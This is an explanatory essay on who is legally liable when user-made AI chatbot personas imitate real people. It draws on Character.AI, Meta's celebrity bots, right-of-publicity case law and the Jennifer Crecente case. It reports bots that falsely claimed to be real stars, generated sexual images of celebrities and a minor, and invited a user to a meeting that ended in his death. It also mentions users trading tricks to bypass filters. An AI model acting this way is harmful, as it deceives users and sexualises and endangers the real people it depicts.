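# Who is responsible when a user-made AI persona impersonates a real person

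## How a chatbot persona of a real person is made, and by whom

A chatbot persona is a character that someone sets up on a chatbot service by typing a name, a description and some instructions, often adding a picture and a voice. An AI model then plays the character in conversation. The best-known service is Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has more than 20 million active users and 18 million personas. Many of the characters come from anime, video games or users' imaginations. Others are based on real people, including singers, athletes, YouTubers and occasionally private individuals. Some public figures build personas of themselves, but disputes arise when someone else builds one without the real person's consent.

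A dispute over a persona that impersonates a real person can involve five parties. The *person depicted* is the real individual, living or dead, whom the persona imitates. The *persona creator* is the user who sets it up. The *chat user* is anyone who talks to the persona, and may also be its creator. The *platform* offers the tool, hosts the persona and shows it to others. The *model provider* is the company whose AI model generates the words, images or voice. One company can be both platform and model provider, as Meta was when it launched its persona tool, AI Studio, in the United States in July 2024, using its own Llama 3.1 model (Meta, 2024). A smaller site may rent its model from another company, in which case both companies are involved in producing every message.

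### The creation page

Kieserman and colleagues document two required fields on Character.AI's creation page: a name of up to 20 characters and a greeting, the persona's opening message, of up to 4,096. The creator can also add a tagline of up to 50 characters, a description of up to 500, and a "definition" of up to 32,000, which can include a backstory and rules of behaviour. Other options include an icon, a voice, up to five tags, and a setting that hides the definition from other users. A chat user may therefore see a name, a face and a friendly greeting but not the pages of instructions behind them. Few creators seem to write that much. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found a long description on 33% of the personas they collected and a definition on only 4%, though they presumably missed hidden definitions.

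The service places the creator's text before the conversation and gives both to a general language model, which predicts what should come next, so making a persona does not involve building a new AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) describes the name, description, definition and greeting as prompts that guide the platform's model.

Kieserman and colleagues found that this guidance influences what a persona says but does not fully determine it. They made 40 copies of one persona, wrote the age 21 into a single field of each (the tagline, description, greeting or definition) and asked every copy how old it was. Thirty-nine gave the right age and one refused to answer, so all four fields evidently reach the model. They then made 50 copies with conflicting ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more conflicting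 ages a copy contained, the more likely it was to give an age that appeared nowhere in its instructions.

AI Studio worked in much the same way, with more help from the company. According to Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024), the creator typed a description, and Meta's software used it to generate a name, a tagline and four profile pictures to choose from. The creator could then rewrite the description, add instructions and sample replies for the persona to copy, and write a welcome message. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting users create or edit characters, but kept existing ones active and moved them onto its latest models. Creators can therefore no longer change their instructions, though Meta can still change the model that uses them.

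### An invented singer

Suppose there is a living singer called Ilse Marrow, with a few hit records and plenty of interviews online. A fan opens the creation page and types her name. He writes a greeting in which Ilse has spotted the user in the front row and sent someone to bring them backstage. His one-line description of her is "flirty, teasing, likes to be in charge." He uploads a press photograph. He doesn't need to describe her accent, her songs or the way she talks to journalists, because the model's training text probably included articles about her and the model fills in the rest. For a private person, the model would have little or nothing to add, so the creator would have to supply those details.

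The platform can first act when a user creates the persona. It could check the name against a list of public figures, ask for proof of consent, or block certain words. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI ran a basic keyword filter on what creators typed, aimed at slurs and profanity. Such a filter would not flag a description that mentions a front row and a backstage pass. They also found a persona whose description included the word "pedophile", reported it, and saw that it was still online several months later.

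The written rules are stricter than the filter. According to ConductAtlas, a site that annotates companies' terms, Character.AI may remove characters it judges to impersonate real people, but its guidelines don't define the "permissible contexts" for a name or likeness. JanitorAI, another persona service, forbids users to share real photographs of private individuals without explicit consent. That rule would not protect Ilse, because she is not a private individual.

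Character.AI makes a persona public unless its creator makes it unlisted, which limits it to people who have the link, or private, which limits it to the creator. Meta's AI Studio offered "Only Me", "Close Friends" and "Everyone". Meta reviewed personas meant for the two wider audiences before they went live, but not those set to "Only Me". That exemption is partly justified, because a private persona cannot deceive a stranger, but it can still generate sexual material about a real person, who will probably never hear of it.

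Once a persona is public, the platform largely decides how many people see it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes curated categories on Character.AI, such as "Featured", and a search page that highlights trending characters. Blake and colleagues report that the service even sent users emails from characters they had not yet met, to draw them further into the library. Some platforms also pay creators. Caveduck lets them earn incentives for public characters, except those with copyrighted or real-world references. It can apply this exception only if the creator or the company marks which characters imitate real people.

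A stranger opens the chat and writes that he would follow Ilse anywhere. The model replies teasingly. He asks what she is wearing and gets a suggestive reply. He asks for more, and within a few turns the exchange is explicit, unless a filter stops it. When he asks whether this is really her, the model may well say yes, because it has been instructed to play Ilse and she has been in the conversation from the first line.

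The explicit message had several contributors. The fan supplied her name and the word "flirty", the stranger asked for the message, the model generated every word, and the platform chose how much its filter would let through. How much each contributes can vary a good deal from one chat to the next. Kieserman and colleagues collected Reddit posts from Character.AI users whose conversations had turned sexual without their asking, sometimes in the middle of a family role-play. Far more users complained that the filter blocked too much, and some traded tricks for getting around it. When a persona misbehaved, some users blamed the company, some blamed the persona's creator, and some asked the complaining user what he had typed to set it off. A few creators put disclaimers in their greetings that they did not fully control what the character might say.

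One of Ilse's real counterparts in the same dataset is a persona titled "CEO Jungkook and you're his assistant", after the K-pop singer. In its greeting, the character smirks at the user and says that good girls don't talk back. The persona had drawn about 25 million interactions, which Kieserman and colleagues define as messages exchanged across all users.

A general assistant can impersonate a real person without a persona creator. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes how Vanniall, an adult performer, tested Meta's general assistant, Muse, by posing as a fan who wanted to practise meeting her at a convention. She asked for pictures of Vanniall, then for a role-play with a new image in each reply, and Muse agreed to stay in character as Vanniall. Early on, Muse refused to portray her as someone who never says no, and one reply stated that her professional work was no evidence of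 what she would consent to in person. It still created a "fictional" Vanniall who was indistinguishable from the real one, and with light prompting the role-play became sexually explicit. Muse then acted out a scene at a convention, the kind of place where a real fan had recently grabbed Vanniall and tried to pull her towards the bathrooms.

In that test, the chat user created the persona by typing a few sentences, and Meta was both platform and model provider. Vanniall was testing her own likeness, so nobody was imitating her against her will. But anyone else could have typed the same requests, and Vanniall would have had no public listing to find.

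### Words, pictures and sound

Ilse has mostly been text so far, but a persona can also have a face and a voice. These often come from separate models, and the persona's creator contributes something different to each. AI Studio personas could generate images on request by default, and the creator could turn on a setting that let them send unrequested images too. To make a custom voice on Character.AI, a user uploads a clear audio clip of 10 to 15 seconds, according to Digital Trends. The fan could cut that clip from any interview. Character.AI has since added characters that sing, speak and move on video.

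Whether the persona types or speaks matters to Ilse in two ways. A chat user who reads a message in her style has some reason to doubt that she wrote it, but less reason if he hears her voice. Several of the newer laws also apply only to a realistic voice or visual likeness, so a statute could cover the same flirtation when it is spoken but not when it is typed.

### How common these personas are

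The best count comes from Lee and Joseph. Between July 2024 and January 2025, their software visited the pages of users whose characters appeared on Character.AI's front page, then the accounts those users followed, and so on, taking up to five random personas from each user. The crawl gathered about 3 million personas and 1.27 million users, and Lee and Joseph analysed the 2.1 million greetings that were in English and longer than 50 letters. They extracted the names in each greeting, grouped names that tended to occur together, and used three language models to match the names to "fandoms", the fictional worlds or real celebrities that fans gather around. One of the researchers then reviewed the labels by hand.

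Fandom personas had drawn 22.3 billion interactions. K-pop performers accounted for 6.6% of these, other celebrities (many of them YouTubers) for 2.4%, and athletes for 1.1%. Together, these personas involving real people drew roughly 2.2 billion interactions.

The number is large, but it counts chats, so it does not show how many such personas exist or how many people used them. Use was also concentrated, with 1.6% of the personas in the crawl drawing more than 80% of all interactions. Lee and Joseph studied greetings rather than conversations, so they cannot say how many of the chats turned sexual. They did not look at whether anyone had consented, and their crawl covered only public personas. Most important for what follows, they dropped every name that appeared in 25 or fewer greetings. This is a sensible way to find fandoms, but it removes almost every private person, so a persona of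 a classmate or an ex-girlfriend could not appear in these figures, however many there were.

Kieserman and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 5.76 million personas from about 338,000 creators. They started from a site map that Character.AI published at the time, but it left out popular personas of real people, including Elon Musk, and of characters from big franchises such as Harry Potter. They tried to fill this gap by collecting the other personas on each creator's page. They did not count personas of real people separately. In the samples they read, 63% of the 1,468 most popular personas and 51% of 1,000 random ones set up an intimate relationship with the user. Neither team measured whether personas of real people follow that pattern.

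Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official Discord server, a chat forum. Half were between 13 and 17, and 59% made their own characters. The forum attracts the keenest users, who are not typical, and Character.AI later barred under-18s from open-ended chat, starting on 25 November 2025. Still, teenagers probably made many of the older personas. Some creators work on a much larger scale. The ten most-followed users in Lee and Joseph's crawl had each made between 100 and 700 characters, and each user's characters had drawn between 216 million and nearly a billion chats in total. A singer might think it worth suing one of these creators, but she would get very little from a fifteen-year-old with two personas, which is one reason claimants look to the companies.

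### Legal terms

**Direct and secondary liability.** A person is directly liable for a wrong they commit, and secondarily liable for helping with someone else's wrong or failing to stop it when the law required them to. To prove secondary liability, a claimant usually has to show some mixture of knowledge, intent, control and profit, depending on the area of law. Much of Ilse's case depends on who counts as the author of the explicit message. If it is the company whose model generated the words, she can say that the company wronged her directly, but if it is the fan who used the company's tool, the company is at most a helper.

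The **right of publicity** is a right under US state law to control certain uses, mostly commercial, of one's name, image, voice or other marks of identity. States disagree about which uses count and whether the right survives death. Free speech limits the right in every state, and courts apply several competing tests to decide where that limit falls.

Recent statutes and bills use the term **digital replica** for a realistic computer-made version of a person's voice or visual likeness, though the exact wording varies. A cloned voice or a photorealistic picture of Ilse would fit most of these definitions, but a text-only persona probably would not, however well it imitates her manner.

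Under Section 230, a 1996 US law, an online service is generally not treated as the publisher of content that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook comment therefore has to sue the commenter, not Facebook. The law does not protect a service from liability for content it created itself, and it counts anyone responsible for the content even "in part" as a creator. Congress chose those words long before websites could generate replies in the voice of a real person, and courts now have to decide whether they cover a company whose model wrote the reply.

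Under a notice-and-takedown rule, a service must remove material after a proper complaint to avoid liability. US copyright law has had such a rule since 1998. The injured person has to find the material and identify it to the service. Ilse could do that for a public persona that uses her name, but not for a private one or for a role-play like the Muse test, which exists only in one user's chat history.

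A safe harbour protects a service from liability if the service meets certain conditions. A common condition is prompt removal after a complaint. US copyright law also requires services to name a contact for complaints and to cut off repeat infringers. A service that misses a condition loses the protection, but the claimant must still prove the underlying wrong. Section 230 is more generous, because a service keeps its immunity even if it ignores every complaint.

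## Meta's celebrity chatbots and the right of publicity

In August 2025, Reuters published *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*. Its reporters had spent several weeks that summer chatting with virtual celebrities on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and found dozens of personas with the names and faces of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and other stars. The personas routinely made sexual advances, often invited the tester to meet up, and often insisted that they were the real actors and singers. When the tester asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters sent photorealistic images of the stars in bathtubs, or in lingerie with their legs spread.

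Users had made many of these personas with Meta's tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift and one of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. When the tester mentioned being single, one of the Swift bots suggested that they "write a love story" about the tester and "a certain blonde singer". The employee had also made chatbots of invented characters, including a dominatrix. Counters on her chatbots showed more than 10 million interactions in total, but it is unknown how many were with the Swift bots.

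Users had also made public personas of child celebrities, including Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old film actor. When the tester asked the Scobell bot for a picture of him at the beach, it generated a lifelike shirtless image.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the company's tools should not have made intimate images of famous adults or any pictures of child celebrities, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's rules. He said the employee had built her bots for product testing. Meta's rules also banned "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if the company had labelled them as parodies. Some of the characters had no label. Meta removed the employee's bots shortly after the reporters began trying them. Just before the story ran, it removed about a dozen others, some labelled and some not.

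In 2023, Meta asked Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and others for permission before launching official characters with their faces. Within a week, Sternlicht (2023) reported that the characters might cause problems for the celebrities' sponsorship deals. Meta's arrangements with the celebrities matter for a lawsuit because they show that a famous face has a price in the chatbot market.

### What a celebrity would have to prove

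The obvious claim is a violation of the right of publicity. Judge Jerome Frank named the right in 1953, in a lawsuit between two chewing-gum companies over baseball cards, and it has since grown state by state.

California has two versions of the right of publicity, and claimants usually plead both. The California Court of Appeal's *Cross v. Facebook, Inc.* (2017) sets out the four elements of the judge-made version. The claimant must show that the defendant used their identity, that the defendant appropriated their name or likeness to its own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", that they did not consent, and that they were injured as a result.

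The other version is section 3344 of California's Civil Code. It applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without consent, either "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or to advertise or sell something. The claimant has to prove everything the common law requires, and also that the use was knowing and directly connected to a commercial purpose. If she succeeds, she can recover her actual losses or $750, whichever is greater, plus the defendant's profits from the use and sometimes punitive damages. The losing side also pays the winner's legal fees, which is a risk for a claimant with a weak case.

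The $750 minimum doesn't multiply with each use of a person's name. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a man's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity without his permission, and a California appeals court allowed him $750 in total. Ten million interactions would therefore not entitle Swift to 10 million minimum awards, though they would help her show that her name was worth something to Meta.

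Judges have applied the common-law version broadly. In the 1980s Bette Midler turned down a Ford commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 1988 that section 3344 did not apply, because the voice in the commercial belonged to someone else. Midler could still sue under the common law, because Ford had deliberately imitated a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell cars. Four years later the same court considered a suit by Vanna White, who turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, over a Samsung advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game board. The court decided that the robot was not her "likeness" under the statute, but that a jury could find Samsung had taken her identity.

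Both disputes concerned advertisements, so they don't settle much about chatbots, but they suggest that a persona's creator can't avoid a claim simply by misspelling the name. A bot called "Tay" that writes break-up songs and lives in Nashville would remind most people of Taylor Swift. It might infringe her right of publicity even if it produced only text, whereas many newer laws would require a realistic voice or picture. The digital-rights group EFF (2017) considers this breadth a mistake and complains that some courts now apply the right to almost any speech that "evokes" a person.

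The right of publicity differs in other states. New York has no common-law right of publicity for living people, and its century-old statute covers a person's name, portrait, picture or voice only when someone uses it for advertising or trade. Indiana's statute also covers gestures and mannerisms. California law is a natural starting point because Meta has its headquarters there, but a court might apply the law of the celebrity's home state instead.

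### Free speech and the video-game avatars

Films, biographies and songs often make money from real people, and the First Amendment protects most of these works. Missouri courts decide whether a work is protected by asking whether it predominantly exploits the commercial value of the person's identity. The test from *Rogers v. Grimaldi*, a dispute over the film *Ginger and Fred*, gives artists more protection. It allows a work to use someone's name unless the name has no real connection with the work or the work is a disguised advertisement.

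California courts ask whether the work is "transformative". The test comes from *Comedy III* (2001), in which an artist sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of The Three Stooges. The California Supreme Court asked whether the celebrities' likenesses were among the "raw materials" of a new work or its "very sum and substance". The artist lost, despite his evident skill, because his customers were essentially buying a picture of the Stooges.

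Judge Bybee (2013), in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation*, found at least five factors in that decision. Besides the raw-materials question, a court considers whether the work is mainly the defendant's own expression, whether its creative parts outweigh its literal ones, and whether the artist's skill merely serves to produce a conventional portrait that exploits the celebrity's fame. In a close case, the court may also consider whether the work's market value comes mostly from that fame.

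Courts have readily allowed some uses of real people's identities. The California Supreme Court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm villains. Sega also won a case over a game that gave a space-age news reporter some of the singer Kierin Kirby's clothes and catchphrases. The law firm Fenwick reports that a California trial court even found that a game's use of the former Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega's likeness was transformative.

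The companies did worse when they copied a person faithfully and let players control the copy. Activision's game *Band Hero* included avatars of the band No Doubt, whose members had spent a day in a motion-capture studio so that the avatars would look and move like them. The band had licensed its likeness and approved up to three of its songs. About two weeks before the release, it learned that players could "unlock" the avatars and make them perform other artists' songs. Players could not change how the avatars looked, but they could make Gwen Stefani, the lead singer, sing in a man's voice.

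Activision argued that all this, together with concerts in outer space, made the game transformative. Justice Willhite disagreed in *No Doubt v. Activision Publishing, Inc.* (2011). He reasoned that, whatever else happened in the game, the avatars were exact depictions of the band doing what had made it famous, and fans bought the game to play as the band or alongside it.

Electronic Arts had a better argument, because its players could change the avatar. Its college football games included a Rutgers quarterback who wore number 13, stood 6 feet 2 inches and weighed 197 pounds, like the real quarterback, Ryan Hart. Players could alter the avatar's face, hair, height and many other features, but not his home town or team. In the Third Circuit's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc.* (2013), two of the three judges thought the editing feature made no difference. They reasoned that an avatar with a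 few changed details was still Hart, while one changed almost completely no longer used his likeness, so nothing of his had been transformed. The majority also worried that any company could copy a person outright and then excuse itself by adding an editing feature. It quoted a brief from the Screen Actors Guild, which imagined the Pope and the Dalai Lama in a violent shooting game that let players adjust their characteristics. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, one of the lawyers on that brief, now leads the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and warned Reuters that a bot claiming to be a real star could encourage stalkers.

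Judge Ambro dissented because he wanted to assess the game as a whole. He counted the editing feature, stadiums, fight songs and cheerleaders as creative work that together protected EA, according to Jackson Walker's *Third Circuit Reverses Summary Judgment in Favor of Video Game Maker*.

Bybee's case concerned the same series of games, and the Ninth Circuit also ruled two to one against EA. EA left the players' names off the jerseys, but users could upload full rosters of real names, and EA let them post pictures with those names on its website. This matters a great deal for chatbots because the users supplied the names, as a persona's creator does, and EA still had to face a claim for building everything else.

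None of these decisions was a final finding of liability. In Hart's case, EA conceded for the purposes of its motion only that it had violated his right of publicity, and its only defense was free speech. EA agreed to settle with the college athletes, according to a later order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A court ruled that a jury could hear No Doubt's claims, the Associated Press (2012) reported, but that case also settled.

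Under the same test, Meta has one argument for a flirting Taylor Swift bot that the game companies lacked. Hart's avatar played football and No Doubt's avatars played rock songs, which is what the real people were famous for, whereas the bot propositions strangers on Messenger, which Swift is not known for doing. A romance with her is fiction, and a novelist who wrote one would have a good free-speech defence. Still, the bot has her name, face, house and tour bus, and people talk to it because it is supposed to be her. She looks much more like the "sum and substance" of the bot than like one of its ingredients.

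Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that the exception for entirely new work didn't seem to apply because the bots simply use the stars' images. His view deserves some extra weight because he was one of the professors behind a brief supporting EA in Hart's case. A judge less sympathetic to game companies would probably also doubt that the exception covers Meta's bots.

The defence could also weaken Meta's position elsewhere in the case. To claim protection under *Comedy III*, Meta would have to present the bot's conversation as mainly its own expression. That would be hard to reconcile with an argument that the conversation came from a user and Meta merely hosted it.

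### When a platform uses someone's identity

The best precedent for Meta is a case it won against Mikel Knight, a country rapper who promoted his music by sending contractors around the United States in vans. In June 2014, two drivers fell asleep at the wheel within a week of each other, and two people died. Someone apparently connected with the victims set up a Facebook page called "Families Against Mikel Knight". Knight objected that commenters were inciting violence against him and his team. When Facebook refused to take the page down, he sued, arguing that Facebook was making money from his name and likeness by selling advertisements beside the page.

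The trial judge let the publicity claims proceed, but the California Court of Appeal reversed and ordered the lower court to strike out the whole lawsuit. Only the users who wrote the page had used Knight's name, and the advertisements beside it did not mention or show him. The judges relied on an earlier case in which Coors advertised beer in *Sports Illustrated* with a drawing that people recognised as the former pitcher Don Newcombe. Newcombe could pursue Coors but not the magazine's publisher, which earned its fee for the advertising space whatever the picture showed. The judges also cited a decision that Google had not "used" the likenesses of nude models whose photographs people had uploaded to its Blogger service.

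The ruling is understandable, because most pages on a social network name or show somebody, and most have advertising nearby. If that counted as commercial use, anyone who disliked a critical post could threaten the platform with a publicity claim. *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Failure to Remove User Pages* (2017), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomed the result, although Goldman, a law professor who had joined a brief for Facebook, doubted that later courts would follow it. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Public Citizen.

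Facebook fared worse in court when it put people into advertisements itself. Its "Sponsored Stories" took a user's name, profile picture and "like" of a brand and turned them into a paid advertisement shown to the user's friends. According to the case-brief site LexPlug, Judge Lucy Koh held in *Fraley v. Facebook* that the users had a plausible claim under section 3344, even though they weren't famous. The users had created the original material in this case too, but Facebook had made something new from it.

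A chatbot persona resembles both cases. A user chooses the celebrity, as the page's creators chose Knight, but the company's model then produces new sentences and pictures in the celebrity's name, which Facebook never did for "Families Against Mikel Knight". The words in section 3344 that may matter most for a persona are "on or in products, merchandise, or goods". The *Cross* judges had no reason to consider those words and left them out when they quoted the statute, because Knight was complaining about advertising. Swift could argue that the bot is itself a product and that her name and face are in it.

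### Two bots of the same singer

Suppose a fan had made a bot identical to one of the Meta employee's Swift bots, with the same name, flirty description and parody label. The two bots would do Swift the same harm, but her claims against Meta over them could end differently.

Swift could easily show that Meta used her identity in the employee's bot. Employers are generally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, and Stone said the bots were product tests, which makes it hard to dismiss them as a hobby. Meta also used her identity knowingly, because someone there chose her. Section 230 protects services from liability for other people's content, so it would be little help with content from Meta's own staff.

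Commercial advantage would be difficult for Swift to prove. Meta could argue that a free test character didn't sell or advertise anything. Swift could answer that Meta offers such characters to keep people on apps that earn money from advertising. The trial judge in Knight's case accepted a similar argument and, as EFF notes, pointed to Facebook's interest in growing its user base, but the appeals court found no benefit that counted in law. Swift would have stronger facts than Knight because people came to the bot for her, and the common-law claim allows for an advantage that isn't commercial. I would be surprised if a court dismissed the claim early, but a jury could still decide that she had proved very little loss.

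In the case of the fan's bot, Meta would first rely on *Cross* to argue that it had supplied a general tool and that the fan had decided whom to imitate. This argument is respectable because nobody at Meta needed to know that the fan had typed Swift's name, whereas EA's artists knew which quarterback they were copying.

However, Meta's software offered creators a tagline and a choice of profile pictures, and its model wrote the replies. The intimate pictures are the hardest for Meta to disown, because its model made them when chat users asked. The fan might never have uploaded a picture of Swift in lingerie or even asked for one, whereas Blogger users had uploaded photographs that already existed. In that respect, Meta resembles EA more than Google.

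The parties would also dispute whether Meta knew about the bot. Meta reviewed personas meant for a wide audience before they went live, so it had a chance to notice a public bot called Taylor Swift. If software did the reviewing, a court would have to decide whether that counts as Meta knowing. Meta would have a much weaker argument that it didn't know after receiving a written complaint. The common-law claim does not require knowledge, as Willhite points out, so Swift could lose under the statute on this point and still win under the common law.

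A newer California rule, Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Zaharoff, 2026). Meta therefore couldn't blame its model for inviting people to Nashville, though it could still blame the fan.

On balance, Swift has the better argument about the pictures, but the text is a closer question. No court has yet ruled on either, and a judge who read *Cross* broadly could dismiss the whole claim over the fan's bot but allow the claim over the employee's bot. The fan could also be liable, since he chose the name and used it. But the statutory claim against him would be doubtful because he earned nothing from the bot and sold no product. He may also have no money worth pursuing.

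### The case for parody

There is a serious argument for Meta's parody rule. People talk about love, money and success partly by talking about famous people, who would rarely license jokes at their own expense. In the 1990s the company Cardtoons sold trading cards that mocked baseball players. A federal appeals court protected the cards, reasoning that parody seldom replaces the thing it mocks. Rose Bird, a chief justice of California, had written earlier that the right of publicity did not protect famous people from "caricature, parody and satire".

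The joke may also be crude. In 1983 *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse, with a small-print disclaimer that it was not to be taken seriously. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Falwell's award for emotional distress because no reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact. That claim differs from a right of publicity claim, but the case shows how much sexual ridicule a public figure may have to tolerate.

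A defender of the Swift bot could build on this by arguing that the bot makes a recognisable joke about her. Swift has written many songs about her own romances, including "Love Story", and the bot tries to recruit each new user as material for the next one. The label also warns users that they aren't talking to her. If Meta had to remove every unauthorised celebrity bot, politicians would be among the first to complain, and Meta would have to remove sharp impressions as well as lazy ones.

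I think this defence would work for some personas, but probably not for the ones that Reuters tested. A label at the top of a chat does little to warn users if the character then insists that it is the real singer. Some users clearly believe what these characters tell them. Reuters also reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man died after a fall, having set out from New Jersey to see a Meta chatbot in New York. The bot, a variant of a persona Meta had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner, had invited him to visit.

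A clear label helps against a claim that the public was deceived, which No Doubt also brought against Activision, but the right of publicity doesn't depend on deception. In a case that the Third Circuit discusses, Elvis Presley's estate sued over an impersonator's stage show in 1981, four years after Presley's death. The court allowed the publicity claim even though nobody in the audience can have thought that Presley was on stage, because skilful imitation alone added no creative element. A bot that makes fun of Swift's songwriting resembles the baseball cards, but one that uses her name and face to flirt, and sends lingerie pictures on request, is closer to the Elvis show.

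### Why the bots have not been tested in court

No lawsuit or regulatory action over these bots appears to have followed. Hathaway's spokesman told Reuters that she was considering her response, and representatives of Swift, Johansson and Gomez either declined to comment or didn't reply. Meta had already deleted some of the bots, and a lawsuit would have drawn more attention to the pictures. A celebrity who sued would also have risked paying Meta's legal fees, as Knight did, over a question no court had decided.

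Public authorities have concentrated on other problems. A US Senate investigation and a letter from 44 attorneys general put pressure on Meta that August, but they responded to an earlier Reuters story about internal guidelines that allowed romantic conversations with children. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026) covers a probe into what Meta's assistant does with users' private messages. According to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026), Virginia and Oregon relied on consumer-protection law when they sued Elon Musk's companies in November 2026 over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok. States can bring such claims without waiting for a celebrity to sue.

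A group of musicians may get an answer about model providers sooner. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed Massachusetts class action in which Isbell and others accuse Suno, an AI music company, of extracting and exploiting the attributes that identify them.

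## Jennifer Crecente and other private people turned into chatbots

On 2 October 2024, Drew Crecente woke to a Google alert about his daughter Jennifer. Her ex-boyfriend had murdered her in Austin, Texas, in February 2006, when she was an 18-year-old high school senior. Crecente had since set up a charity in her name to prevent teen dating violence, and he used the alert to track mentions of her. The alert led him to a Character.AI persona with her full name, her yearbook photograph and a large button inviting visitors to chat.

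The profile falsely presented Jennifer as a living video-game journalist who kept up with the latest entertainment news, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). Her father thought AI might have written the biography and confused her with his brother Brian, who founded the gaming site Kotaku. He did not recognise the creator's username. Business Insider's *An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (2024) reported that a counter showed at least 69 chats. Her father never started one himself, so the press described the persona's profile but not its conversations.

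Crecente used Character.AI's support form to ask the company to remove the persona, keep its data on whoever had uploaded it, and prevent anyone from creating another with Jennifer's name or likeness. He got an automated reply with a case number. His brother complained on X, where he had almost 31,000 followers, and about an hour and a half later the company told the brother that it had removed the persona for violating its impersonation policy. Crecente had still heard nothing more when he spoke to Business Insider, and he worried about families with no journalist to complain for them.

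His other two requests mattered as much as the removal. Without the uploader's data, the family would have only a username, which isn't enough to sue anyone. Without a block, any user could recreate the persona within minutes by retyping Jennifer's name and uploading the same photograph. In a letter quoted by the Daily Dot (2024), Crecente also objected to the "commercial use" of a murdered student and wrote that the persona intentionally inflicted emotional distress on her family. Both objections correspond to legal claims, but he would have had trouble proving either.

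Later that month, The Telegraph found personas of two dead British teenagers on the same service. Molly Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered 16-year-old Brianna Ghey in 2023. The BBC's *'Sickening' Molly Russell chatbots found on Character.ai* reports that Character.AI deleted these personas too once it heard about them. The charity set up in Molly's memory called them an "utterly reprehensible failure of moderation". Ofcom, the British communications regulator, later confirmed that the Online Safety Act can apply to user-made chatbots.

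Users had also imitated Brianna's mother, Esther, according to Newsio's *'A gut punch'* (2024). Esther is alive, and at least in the United States, a living person can bring several claims that a dead person's family cannot.

### The ban on impersonation

Character.AI's terms of service forbade users to "impersonate any person or entity". Read literally, this rule also banned the personas of Elon Musk and Nicki Minaj that the company was hosting at the time. When The Washington Post asked about such characters, a spokeswoman said the company investigated reports of impersonation and removed characters that broke the rules. She also mentioned blocklists, but Jennifer's name was evidently not on one. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, objected that the company was leaving it to the people harmed to find the violations.

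It is debatable whether Jennifer's persona impersonated her. Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that it was "not quite impersonation", because the page seemed open about being AI, though he didn't think it was parody either. The profile called her an "AI character", but Futurism pointed out that nothing on it suggested the girl in the photograph had been a real person. A visitor who knew he was chatting with software might still not realize that it was using a murder victim's name and face.

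The ban would do little for Crecente in court, because terms of service are a contract between a company and its users, and an outsider usually can't enforce them. In the version archived by ConductAtlas, Character.AI also disclaims all liability for user-made characters and for anything the AI generates. A user may have accepted that disclaimer, but it doesn't bind a bereaved father who never signed up.

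### A murdered student's commercial value

The right of publicity mostly helps people whose names have commercial value. California also lets ordinary people sue, as Facebook users did in *Fraley*, but those users appeared in advertisements, which is usually not true of a private person whose persona is one of millions on a chatbot site.

After a person dies, the claim also depends on the state. Indiana protects a person's identity for 100 years after death and California for 70, while some states offer no protection. A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right that can continue after the person dies. Texas, where Jennifer lived and died, protects the dead for 50 years, so her protection lasts until 2056.

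Chapter 26 of the Texas Property Code, *Use of a Deceased Individual's Name, Voice, Signature, Photograph, or Likeness*, governs who holds the right to control those uses. If the dead person left no spouse, children or grandchildren and had not transferred the right to anyone, it belongs to the surviving parents. People who share the right can exercise it only if together they own more than half of it. Jennifer's parents are divorced and run separate charities in her name. If each of them owns half, neither can sue without the other.

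Her parents' main obstacle would be a condition near the start of the chapter that limits it to people whose name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness had commercial value when they died or "comes to have commercial value" later. An 18-year-old student's name has none in the ordinary sense, so they would have to show that it gained some after her death. They could point to the charities that have made her name known, though those promote a cause and don't sell her name. It would be circular to argue that her name has commercial value because a company valued at a billion dollars was using it in its product, since the same would be true of anyone a company copied and the condition would exclude nobody. Sixty-nine chats are also poor evidence of a market when the service's popular characters draw more than 20 million. The Texas Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions for Registration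 of a Property Right* refers to a dead person's "marketable traits", and Crecente would have to argue in court that his murdered daughter had such traits.

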